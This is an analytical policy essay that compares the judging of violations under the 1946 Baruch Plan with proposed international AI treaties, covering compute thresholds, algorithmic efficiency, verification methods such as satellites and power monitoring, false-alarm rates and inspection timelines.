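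Baruch's most controversial proposal was that no country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator of the atomic energy rules. Under the UN Charter, the Council could punish a country only if none of its five permanent members, which included the Soviet Union, used a veto. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic energy mainly so that the Council could act quickly. He thought that another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but only 12 months if it seized one of the Authority's plants, and perhaps much less if it had prepared in secret. That was more pessimistic than the consultants' estimate of a year or more, and it left little time for debate.

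The Council had eleven members in 1946 and needed seven votes for a decision. Without a veto, any seven could have condemned the Soviet Union, which had few allies among them. The same rule would have applied to the United States, but it could usually expect a majority. Delegates applauded the speech, but Time magazine reported that many privately criticised the veto clause as "unrealistic".

### The Soviet reply

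Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, responded on 19 June by proposing that governments begin with a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their existing bombs within three months of concluding the agreement, and each would pass laws to punish violators. One committee would study the exchange of scientific information, and another how to ensure compliance, including sanctions. Gromyko opposed any weakening of the veto, and in July he told the Commission that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

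Gromyko's proposed treaty was much easier to sign than the American one but much harder to enforce. Countries would keep their own mines and reactors, so a judge would again need to know whether they were for peaceful or military use. Punishment under national law might work against a rogue scientist, but it would be useless if the government itself had ordered the bomb. The historian Joseph Nogee, whom Wu quotes, concluded that Gromyko had presented a few principles but "no plan at all", and was deliberately vague about the form of control.

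The Soviet position changed during the autumn. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which uses documents from Stalin's papers, describes a 12 October letter in which Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that it looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, inside the Security Council system, and Stalin approved.

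By the end of December Gromyko had told the Commission that inspection bodies should decide by majority "in appropriate cases". He still insisted on the veto when the Security Council voted on sanctions, which would have let the Soviet Union block any punishment. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported both statements from the same meeting. The Soviet position was less clear on the step between inspection and sanctions, an official decision that a country had broken the treaty.

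### What the Commission said about judging

In September, the Commission's scientists agreed unanimously that the available facts gave no reason to think effective control was technologically impossible, although the Soviet member complained that the information was limited and incomplete. The scientists left political questions, including enforcement, to other committees.

Baruch presented a draft of the Commission's recommendations on 5 December, and Gromyko sent the text to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946). In this version, which survives in English as a translation back from Russian, the five permanent members of the Council "should agree not to use their right of veto" to protect a violator. The final text was stricter. Once the treaty had defined the crimes and fixed the penalties, a wilful violator would have no legal right, "by 'veto' or otherwise", to escape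 the consequences. A veto would therefore have no effect in such a case, whereas the draft had relied on five governments to keep a promise about how they would vote. The committee that prepared the report could not agree on the disputed words and left them to the full Commission. Gromyko said the objection was to the substance, not just the wording.

On 30 December the Commission approved the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report's recommendations contain one sentence on how to decide whether a country is guilty: the "judicial or other processes" for determining violations and punishments should be "swift and certain". That wording would allow almost any arrangement, including an international court or a political council.

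The surrounding text suggests several possible judges. The control agency would immediately report serious violations to the treaty's members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. It would first have to decide that a serious violation had occurred, so its report might have served as a finding even if a court was supposed to rule later. CIGI's protocol for AI has a similar overlap between its agency and its adjudicator. The UN Atomic Energy Commission also noted that a violation might be grave enough to justify self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and a country that relied on this would have judged the violation itself.

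Another change made violations harder to judge. The Commission found that the agency did not have to own mines or ore still in the ground. Countries could run declared mines under licence and inspection, and the agency would look for missing ore. The consultants had used the opening of a mine as their simplest example of a danger signal, but countries could now open declared mines, so the agency again had to judge what happened to the ore.

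The Commission also gave itself the power to decide, by majority vote, when each stage of control was complete and the next could begin. The treaty would specify the stages, and the Americans would give up their bombs at some point in the sequence. A body in which they had just won ten votes out of twelve would therefore decide whether that point had come. To the Soviet Union, this must have looked much like letting the United States judge its own compliance.

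The Security Council failed to agree on the first report and sent the problem back to the Commission in March 1947. The Commission's second report, in September, elaborated its proposals for control. Ten members approved it, Poland abstained, and this time the Soviet Union voted against. In its *Third report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1948), dated 17 May, the UN Atomic Energy Commission reported an impasse and asked to suspend its work. The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the three reports that summer. In the autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan in a non-binding resolution, by 40 votes to 6 with 4 abstentions. The talks stopped in November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. No treaty ever specified who would judge violations, which the plan had left to "judicial or other processes".

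### How much did the dispute over judging matter?

At the time, the veto looked like the main obstacle, and Kihss called it the only major item of divergence in the December vote. If it was, the two sides might have found a compromise. A court or a majority of governments could have established the facts, while the permanent members of the Security Council kept their veto over penalties. The Soviet Union could then have blocked UN sanctions against itself, but not a public finding that it had broken the rules.

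The later negotiations suggest that the disagreement went much deeper than the choice of a judge. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed twelve amendments to the first report, which the Commission did not accept. The amendments raised questions that agreeing on a judge would not have settled. According to Wu, these included whether there should be one treaty or several, which should come first, and whether the Authority could do research on atomic weapons.

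The disagreement over whether disarmament or controls should come first was probably a bigger problem than the veto. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed within three months. Baruch offered to stop making them only after an adequate control system was working and the punishments were in place. Acheson's committee had already told the Secretary of State that the plan did not require the United States to stop at the outset, and that the American government would have to decide when to do so. A paper held by the National Library of New Zealand records the complaint that Baruch's plan "postponed everything essential". Both governments had a point. The Soviet proposal would have required the United States to disarm in return for a promise, and Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories to foreigners while its main rival still had the bomb.

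Historians divide the blame differently. Nogee saw the deadlock of early 1947 as ominous because the Soviet Union had made its criticism part of its ideological conflict with the West. Wu is harder on the Americans. She argues that they relied too heavily on a technical plan for control and paid too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. A history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office, emphasises that neither side would give up its main protection: the United States would not surrender its bombs without adequate controls, and the Soviet Union would not surrender its veto.

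The Wilson Center's account gives the least support to the idea that the talks were a missed opportunity. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. He followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the Soviet bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up the American one. This is a negotiator's recollection, so it deserves some caution, but the date of the Soviet programme supports it.

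The plan therefore probably failed because of the bomb and the distrust around it, and better rules for judging violations would not have saved it. But even if Stalin had been willing to sign, the negotiators would still have had to find a judge that the Soviet Union could trust in a United Nations where it usually lost the vote. Baruch proposed removing the veto, which would have given Moscow even less reason to trust the verdict.

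## What counts as a violation when only one developer is lawful?

The atomic plan of 1946 would have outlawed every uranium mine that the international Authority did not run, whatever the mine's purpose. A rule this simple works only for an activity that nobody outside the monopoly has a legitimate reason to do, and people outside an AGI project do have legitimate reasons to train AI models.

AI training uses chips that can also run chatbots, and smaller training runs produce spam filters and weather forecasts. Banning all training outside the joint project would make violations easy to judge, but it would also shut down a good part of the software industry. The designs therefore let others train models below a limit on computing or risk. This means a training run can start lawfully and become a violation partway through. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a run that ends at 1.1 × 10²⁴ is lawful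 for about the first nine-tenths of its computation.

A rule about chips resembles a rule about uranium more than a rule about training does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes requiring owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Someone who kept twenty in an undeclared warehouse would break the rule even if the chips were still in their boxes, so a judge would only have to count them. The threshold comes from the training limits, because 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

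This rule is narrower than the one for uranium, because anyone can still own AI chips if they are kept in a declared building. Proving that a country hid its chips does not prove that it trained anything on them. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they measure computing capacity instead of listing products.

### What outsiders could still do

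Under MAGIC, work on narrow AI would continue as before, but the limit applies to the number of operations, whatever their purpose. A drug company that spent 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a model of proteins would break it without building anything general. Scher and colleagues propose exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, which could cover runs above their limit. Their agreement's technical staff would grant the exemptions, subject to an American or Chinese veto. An earlier version, Article IV on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires a two-thirds vote of the executive council instead. Under either version, somebody would have to check that exempted work stayed within its exemption. The drug company might add general text to its training data so that the model could read doctors' notes, and then add more, and a judge would have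 to decide when it stopped being a medical model.

Most designs also leave people free to run models that already exist. Running a model, which engineers call inference, does not change its weights. But a company can save the model's answers, grade them, and train on the best ones. Most of the computing in that process is lawful inference, and the training at the end may be small.

Ordinary data centres raise the same problem that the 1946 consultants had with privately run power reactors, which was that the plant was legal and only its misuse was illegal. The same chips can serve customers during the day and train a model at night. Scher and colleagues ask governments to avoid housing AI chips with other computers, but admit that companies commonly mix them and that separating them may not be worth the trouble.

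### Four limits applied to one model

The Chinese company DeepSeek used an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model, according to Scher and colleagues. Suppose a company outside the joint project repeated that training run under each of the four designs that set a limit for such companies.

According to Scholefield and colleagues, Tolga Bilge's treaty would give the Joint AI Safety Laboratory a monopoly above 10²³ FLOP. The company's run would be forty times that limit. Nobody, including the laboratory, could go above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Under MAGIC, for which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴, the run would be four times the limit. Under Intelsat for AGI, the company could repeat the run two hundred times without exceeding the limit of 10²⁷.

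These numbers reflect different ideas of what a monopoly is for. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the largest training runs of 2026 at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and their growth at roughly 3.5 times a year. Intelsat for AGI would therefore have outlawed no model trained so far, though developers would reach its limit in about a year. MAGIC's limit would have caught between 50 and 100 models by mid-2025. A run at that limit costs around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, so the possible violators would include many universities and medium-sized companies.

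CIGI's protocol sets no numerical threshold, only a "tolerable" level of risk that it reserves for its joint laboratory. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the protocol to apply eventually to every country, so that none imposes unacceptable risks on the rest of humanity. Whether the company broke the rule would depend on how the scientific commission classified its model. The classification could track real danger more closely than a FLOP count does, but the company might not learn its model's tier until it had finished training.

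Even the FLOP count is open to argument. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do much of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to multiply, so a defence lawyer could argue that hardly any of a modern training run counts. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

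Intelsat for AGI also allows for a breach that depends on approval more than on the size of the training run. The draft treaty, which MacAskill wrote for Forethought, lets members train above 10²⁷ FLOP with approval and oversight, so if two members trained identical models above that threshold, only the one without approval would be in breach. A judge could usually settle such a case by checking whether the member had approval. It would be harder to judge a member that had approval for 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP and used 3 × 10²⁷, or one that cooperated with every inspection but whose approved model turned out to be good at AI research, which the oversight is meant to prevent. The draft has no rule for either case.

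The draft treaty is stricter with non-members in one respect. Members promise not to train above the limit without approval, whereas a non-member loses its good standing if it has "tried" to. A non-member would therefore lose its good standing if a run planned for 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP crashed at 4 × 10²⁶, even though a member with the same run would have stayed within the limit.

### How a fixed limit erodes

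The faster algorithms improve, the faster a compute threshold weakens. If a capability needs C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, then after t years it needs C ÷ rᵗ. With a threefold improvement each year, a capability that now needs 10²⁴ FLOP would need 10²⁴ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²², after three years.

The usual estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year. It comes from a 2024 analysis of 231 language models, summarised in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The analysis found that the compute needed halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. It stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research group Epoch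 AI in February 2026, includes the later stages of training. Its best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. One calculation in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher rate.

The table applies these rates to a run that today takes a thousand H100s about a month.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after three years for what 10²⁴ achieves today | Hardware needed |
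|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end, Epoch AI) | 1.25 × 10²³ | 125 H100s for a month |
| 3× (2024 analysis) | 3.7 × 10²² | 37 H100s for a month |
| 10× (best guess, Epoch AI) | 10²¹ | One H100 for a month |
| 50× (high end, Epoch AI) | 8 × 10¹⁸ | One H100 for under six hours |
| 60× (MIRI) | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | One H100 for about three hours |

The bottom rows are probably too alarming. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend heavily on the size of the run. Over about a decade, efficiency rose roughly 3,360-fold for large models, but perhaps only 20-fold for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, so a rate measured on large models may not hold down to a single chip. Epoch AI also considers the evidence for its own estimate "pretty shoddy", and suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data, which an outsider would have to obtain.

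If training became ten times more efficient each year, a fixed compute threshold would soon stop protecting the monopoly. After three years, a developer who stayed just below MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could build what would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP at the start, which is MacAskill's limit. The project would lose its monopoly without anyone breaking a rule. To prevent this, the members would have to lower the limit to 10²¹ FLOP by the end of those three years. That is a tenth of the level at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring, which they chose partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

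Old findings become less informative when the limit changes. Suppose inspectors clear a country that trained a model with 5 × 10²² FLOP, and three years later the members lower the limit to 3.7 × 10²². The clearance was correct, but the same run would now be a violation. It would also produce a much stronger model. If training efficiency triples each year, the run would now match one that used 1.35 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the original methods. The country's clean record therefore shows very little about what it could build today on the same computers. Inspectors would at least have to record the date of the run and the limit in force at the time.

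The rules are less clear for models trained before the limit is lowered. Miotti and Wasil would ban developing, possessing or using systems above their limit, and they expect governments to lower it over time. Unless each revision exempted earlier models, a company could end up illegally possessing a model it had trained lawfully.

Governments would also have to revise limits quickly. Under Miotti and Wasil's yearly review, a tenfold gain could build up between meetings. Scholefield and colleagues cite two researchers who want revisions as often as every couple of months. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body change a limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the executive council's approval. Frequent changes would catch some developers mid-run, and a judge would need to know whether the limit from the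 run's first day or its last day applied.

### Downloaded weights and borrowed answers

An outsider can start from an existing model, because many developers publish their models' weights and anyone who has downloaded them can continue the training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, by an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, so anyone who has downloaded it has a model that MAGIC would have forbidden them to make. The best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by months, so if a monopoly began now, outsiders all over the world would already have models close to the frontier. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*), which fits on a cheap hard drive.

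MAGIC's limit applies to training runs, so it would apparently not count the operations that somebody else had already used to train the weights. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, meaning any training after the first stage. This is a fortieth of the compute that went into DeepSeek-R1. They say the limit is for models that predate their agreement, but their definition of post-training also covers later ones. The definition also leaves open whether several runs count as one. If five companies in turn each added 9 × 10²² FLOP of training to the same model, each could claim to have stayed within the limit, although the model would have received 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP in total.

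Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one, is even harder to regulate with a compute threshold. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the stronger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. If a general-purpose model could match that, which is far from certain, an outsider could use 3 × 10²² FLOP to get most of the abilities of a model trained with 10²⁴.

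The teacher model might even belong to the joint project. MacAskill would let non-members in good standing buy access to some of the project's models. A country could pay for millions of answers, train its own model on them while staying below the limit, and keep its good standing. The project could forbid this in its terms of sale, but a country that did it anyway would be breaking a contract. The treaty would need another clause for this to count as unauthorised development.

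### Computing that may not count as training

A developer can also divide one run among several sites, which makes it harder to decide whom to blame. The compute threshold applies to the total wherever the chips are, and Scher and colleagues would also treat chips in different buildings as one cluster if they work on a task together. Suppose four countries each host 3 × 10²³ FLOP of a run that adds up to 1.2 × 10²⁴. The total exceeds MAGIC's limit, but no country's share does. If each government is responsible only for what happens on its own territory, all four have a defence. A workable rule would have to hold every host responsible for the total, at least if it knew about the others.

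Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt a task many times and adjusting its weights towards the attempts that worked. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which would be inference if done on its own. Article II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the later agreement both define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, and both expressly include reinforcement learning, so on a natural reading producing the attempts counts as part of the training run. A developer could try to get round this by producing the attempts in one data centre, describing that work as customer service, and adjusting the weights in another.

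The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that newer methods improve a model's capabilities after training by using more computing on each answer. According to research cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a developer who uses ten to a hundred times more computing on training can reduce the computing needed for inference by about a factor of ten. Conversely, a developer limited to a training run of 10²³ FLOP could use ten times more computing on each answer and get roughly the capabilities that a run of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP would provide. A limit on training compute would not count this extra computing. Barnett thinks governments might then have to monitor inference too, though he adds that dangerous amounts of it may need large clusters that inspectors already watch.

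AI agents that do research widen the gap. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but Barnett points out that a few chips in a single cluster can run it. If the model can improve AI algorithms, its owner can erode the threshold faster without training anything. This has begun modestly inside the companies. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports signs that AI is already helping the people who build Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. By mid-2026, they completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of their working days, up from about 2% a year earlier.

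Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that would greatly reduce the computing needed for advanced AI or make it possible to train such systems outside monitored sites. A company that set its agents to look for such methods would plainly be in breach. But suppose it asked them to make its medical software faster and they found a better way to train any model. The agreement would have governments set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, so it would make sense for the offence to be failing to report the method. None of the four monopoly designs has a comparable rule, and under MAGIC the company could carry on.

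### Preparing to train

MAGIC's moratorium covers training, so a government could buy chips, build a power station, hire two hundred engineers and write all the code without violating it. MAGIC's members could still refuse to sell that government the chips. By the time its training run crossed the limit, the other governments might have only weeks left to respond.

The obvious remedy is to make preparation an offence, which Scher and colleagues do in two ways. Their rule on undeclared chips applies before anyone switches the chips on. They also forbid governments to "seek to develop" superintelligence, and their definition of dangerous activities includes the steps that lead up to it. The chip rule is much easier to apply. A power station and two hundred engineers could belong to a secret project or to an ordinary cloud company, so a judge could not find a government in violation on that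 evidence alone without deciding what it was planning.

### Act, purpose or capability

A treaty can define the offence by what the developer did, what it was trying to achieve, or what its model can do. Governments' real concern is capability, and MIRI would prefer to regulate it directly. But nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be impossible to contain. A developer can estimate how much compute it will use before it starts, which also makes a compute limit hard to cross by accident.

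Capability is difficult to prove even afterwards. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in how testers phrase a question can alter the results considerably. They also cite an argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer every biology exam question correctly and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Tests are therefore better evidence that a developer complied than that it broke the rules, and they are possible only if the developer hands over the model.

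Miotti and Wasil use both standards. Their treaty bans systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and also bans human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence, regardless of compute. The second ban would cover a distilled model that stayed below the limit. But they define AGI as human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks, and a prosecutor could argue that the leading public models of 2026 already qualify. If so, those models' customers would be violators too, because the ban extends to use.

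A test based on purpose would distinguish the drug company from the secret weapons laboratory, which a compute threshold cannot do. But purpose is hard to prove, because the evidence is mostly in people's heads and private messages, and a government that wanted AGI would claim to be working on medicine.

Scher and colleagues propose a rule based on purpose that doesn't require proof of purpose. Under their Article II, development that breaks the training limits without explicit authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has nearly the same clause. A judge would need to establish only that the run broke the limits and that nobody had authorised it. The clause gives the accused no opportunity to show that it had a different aim.

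The presumption makes sense for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a hidden military data centre, whose owner has no plausible innocent explanation. It makes much less sense for runs just above 10²² FLOP, the threshold above which the agreement requires approval. A laboratory that used 2 × 10²² FLOP without asking would arguably have broken the limits, and sixteen H100s could do that in about two weeks for something like $20,000 at MIRI's prices. The law would then presume that a careless laboratory with a small grant had been trying to build superintelligence, which the agreement defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

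The 1946 consultants made a similar leap when they treated an illegal mine as a sign of warlike purposes. The presumption matters when governments choose a response, which under this agreement could go beyond sanctions to disrupting the unauthorised project. It is not needed to establish a breach, because the unauthorised run is already forbidden. If the accused could rebut the presumption, the laboratory could offer its grant application as evidence of its purpose, while the operators of the hidden data centre would still have a great deal to explain.

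## How would suspicion become evidence, and how quickly?

To establish a violation in the test case of the hundred-thousand-chip data centre with four months of missing records, a judge would need to know who controls the chips, whether they trained a model, and whether the training went over the limit. No single source of evidence answers all three questions, and a determined government can partly defeat each source.

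### What each kind of evidence can prove

Sales records are most useful for showing who owns chips. Public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, but about a million chips would remain unaccounted for, enough for ten data centres like the one in the test case. Knowing who owns a chip is also little help in finding it, since Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips.

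Satellites can find the largest data centres without anyone's permission. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 chips, mainly because data centres of that size need distinctive cooling equipment. They cite a program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A thousand chips need only the kind of chiller found on hospitals and hotels. Satellites would therefore be much more useful for enforcing MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP than for MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴, which a thousand chips can reach in a month.

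Electricity data can reveal smaller sites if the local utility cooperates. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts around the clock, about the same as 20 American households. Utilities already search for loads of this size. BC Hydro in Canada compared the power on its lines with its customers' meter readings, and cut electricity theft, much of it by cannabis growers, by more than 80%. But Parshall assumes that investigators can trust the grid data, which they can't do if the suspect is a government that controls the utility.

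A heavy, constant electrical load is also weak evidence of AI training. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have one too, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists climate simulation and financial modelling among the computing jobs that cannot be distinguished from training by power use alone.

A power meter at the data centre itself could better distinguish training from running chatbots. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again, roughly once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. Running chatbots normally doesn't produce this cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a method of detecting the cycle. With five-minute recordings and a 1% false-alarm rate, they detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide.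 Against the most effective disguise they tried, they detected 87% of runs within a day. They used simulated data, partly because measurements from real facilities are proprietary, so the method may do worse in practice.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would not settle the test case. Running a model on a large batch of documents is lawful and can have a similar cycle, and so does training that stays below the limit. A judge could not tell from five minutes of power readings whether a run would stop at 10²³ FLOP or continue to 10²⁵.

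Sensors on individual chips are more precise, but their false alarms add up across many chips. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that one chip drew during permitted work and then flagged anything different. The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among chatbot work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is a tiny sample, but at the same rate a hundred thousand chips would produce over 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine many readings before acting.

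Cloud providers' logs come closest to measuring the offence, because they record how many chips a customer used and for how long. A customer who rented 200 H100s for 30 days could have performed at most about 2 × 10²³ useful operations on them, a fifth of MAGIC's limit. A judge could rule out a breach on those chips without reading any code. If the customer had rented 2,000, the log would show only that a breach was possible. Providers also need to know who their customers are. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, provided for identity checks on foreign customers. In the test case, the logs may be the owner's own, and some are missing.

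Inspectors inside the building can count the chips, question the staff, and rerun some of the declared work to check the results the owner reported. They cannot rerun work that nobody recorded, and someone may have taken away a copy of the finished model months earlier.

Governments are also reluctant to demand inspections. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can call for a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Nobody has ever used this power, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*.

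Governments might find random inspections easier to accept because being chosen doesn't imply suspicion. Parshall estimates how many would be needed in the United States to have a 95% chance of finding at least one site of a hidden network within two years. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP used about 130 small sites, fewer than 3,000 visits a year would be enough, compared with the roughly 30,000 a year that the American workplace-safety agency carries out. But a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 13 sites, and the same chance of finding one would require about 24,000 visits a year. By the same arithmetic, a run at MAGIC's limit would need two sites and require about 90,000 visits a year. These figures assume that inspectors never overlook anything on a visit.

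Whistleblowers can reveal what people intended, which sensors cannot detect. An engineer might testify that the missing four months were spent on a training run, that a minister ordered it, and that somebody deleted the logs. A large secret project would have to trust many such people. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, but expect fewer people to know such secrets as AI takes over engineering work.

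A whistleblower may also be mistaken, have a grudge or want a reward. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Such rewards would probably bring in more reports, both true and false, so a judge would want documents or an inspection to support a whistleblower's report.

### How often would an alarm be right?

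An invented example shows why false alarms matter. Suppose 1% of states are hiding a project, and monitoring flags 80% of them but also 5% of the innocent states. In 10,000 checks of randomly chosen states, it would raise 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 14% of the alarms would be correct.

In general, if a share *p* of states are cheating, monitoring detects a share *d* of the cheats, and a share *f* of innocent states set off false alarms, the chance that an alarm is right is:

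*pd* ÷ [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.5%, about 62% of alarms would be correct. Improving detection would help much less. With a 5% false-alarm rate, only 17% of alarms would be correct even if monitoring caught every cheat.

The share of parties that are cheating could be below 1%. For nuclear weapons, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) assumes that each of ten states has a 0.5% chance a year of starting a secret programme, and that inspectors have about a 90% chance of detecting one. With those figures, if inspectors wrongly flagged 5% of compliant states each year, only 8% of their alarms would be correct. If they wrongly flagged 0.5%, 47% would be correct.

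A monopoly might reduce false alarms by removing an innocent explanation. If twenty companies were licensed to do frontier training, evidence of an enormous training run would mean little until someone checked the licences. Under a monopoly, a run above the limit and outside the project would be a breach unless the project had approved it.

But many data centres would still be lawful, because a monopoly would not close the ones that run chatbots or train small models. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A warehouse of undeclared chips might be as clear a danger signal as an illegal uranium mine under the 1946 plan, but a large electricity bill would not be. With only satellite images and electricity bills, inspectors probably could not get the false-alarm rate as low as 0.5%.

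Meters inside data centres might achieve it. When Kimpson and colleagues combined a day's readings, they got 3 false alarms from 2,000 simulated data centres doing lawful work, a rate of 0.15%. If real data centres behaved the same way, an alarm in the invented example would be right about 84% of the time. However, the simulated data centres mostly ran chatbots. A drug company lawfully training a large model of proteins would set off an alarm, because the meter would correctly detect training.

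How much a monopoly reduces false alarms therefore depends on the limit on training compute. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, there would be few suspects, because only a very large data centre could exceed it in a reasonable time, but those suspects could lawfully do a great deal of training. If it were 10²⁴ FLOP, most large training runs would be illegal, but thousands of ordinary-looking buildings could house one.

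Combining different kinds of evidence would probably help more than the monopoly. If a second test with the same 80% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate also raised an alarm, the chance that the state was guilty would rise from 14% to 72%. A third alarm would raise it to 98%. These figures hold only if the tests make mistakes for different reasons. For example, the drug company's protein model could set off both the building's power meter and the sensors on its chips, but the company's employees would have no secret AGI project to report.

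Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent kinds of verification: security features in the chips, two kinds of external device, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think a state could probably get round the technical methods until researchers have done much more work on them. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

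### How much time would a judge have?

If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 of them would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and 1,000 would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

Both times could be much shorter. Eight-bit arithmetic would roughly halve them, and Nvidia's newer B200 chip is a little over twice as fast as the H100. With both improvements, a hundred thousand chips could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 64 days. Parshall also notes that while chips, methods and budgets improve at today's rates, no run longer than about four and a half months is worth starting, because a run started later with better technology would overtake it. If an agreement slowed that progress, runs of up to two years could make sense.

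*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains the fastest timetable of any published treaty design. An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the executive council then ordered an inspection, the state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

The table compares these deadlines with three findings by the board of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency.

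| Procedure | Time | 290-day run to 10²⁷ FLOP | 29-day run to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft AI treaty: explanation, then access for inspectors | 6 days | 2% complete | 21% complete |
| North Korea, 1993: request for a special inspection to finding | 51 days | 18% complete | Finished |
| Iran, 2002–2005: exposure of secret nuclear sites to finding | About 3 years | Time for almost 4 runs | Time for about 39 runs |
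| Syria, 2007–2011: Israel's bombing of a suspected reactor to finding | About 3 years 9 months | Time for almost 5 runs | Time for about 47 runs |

The draft treaty's six days cover only its deadlines, not the time needed to carry out an inspection or reach political agreement on one. The council can order an inspection only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of itself.

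The North Korean case moved quickly, largely because North Korea refused to admit the inspectors. The board had to prove only that North Korea had not met its inspection obligations, not that it had hidden plutonium. The Iranian case took much longer, partly because governments held back a formal finding while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran, a delay that better sensors would not have shortened.

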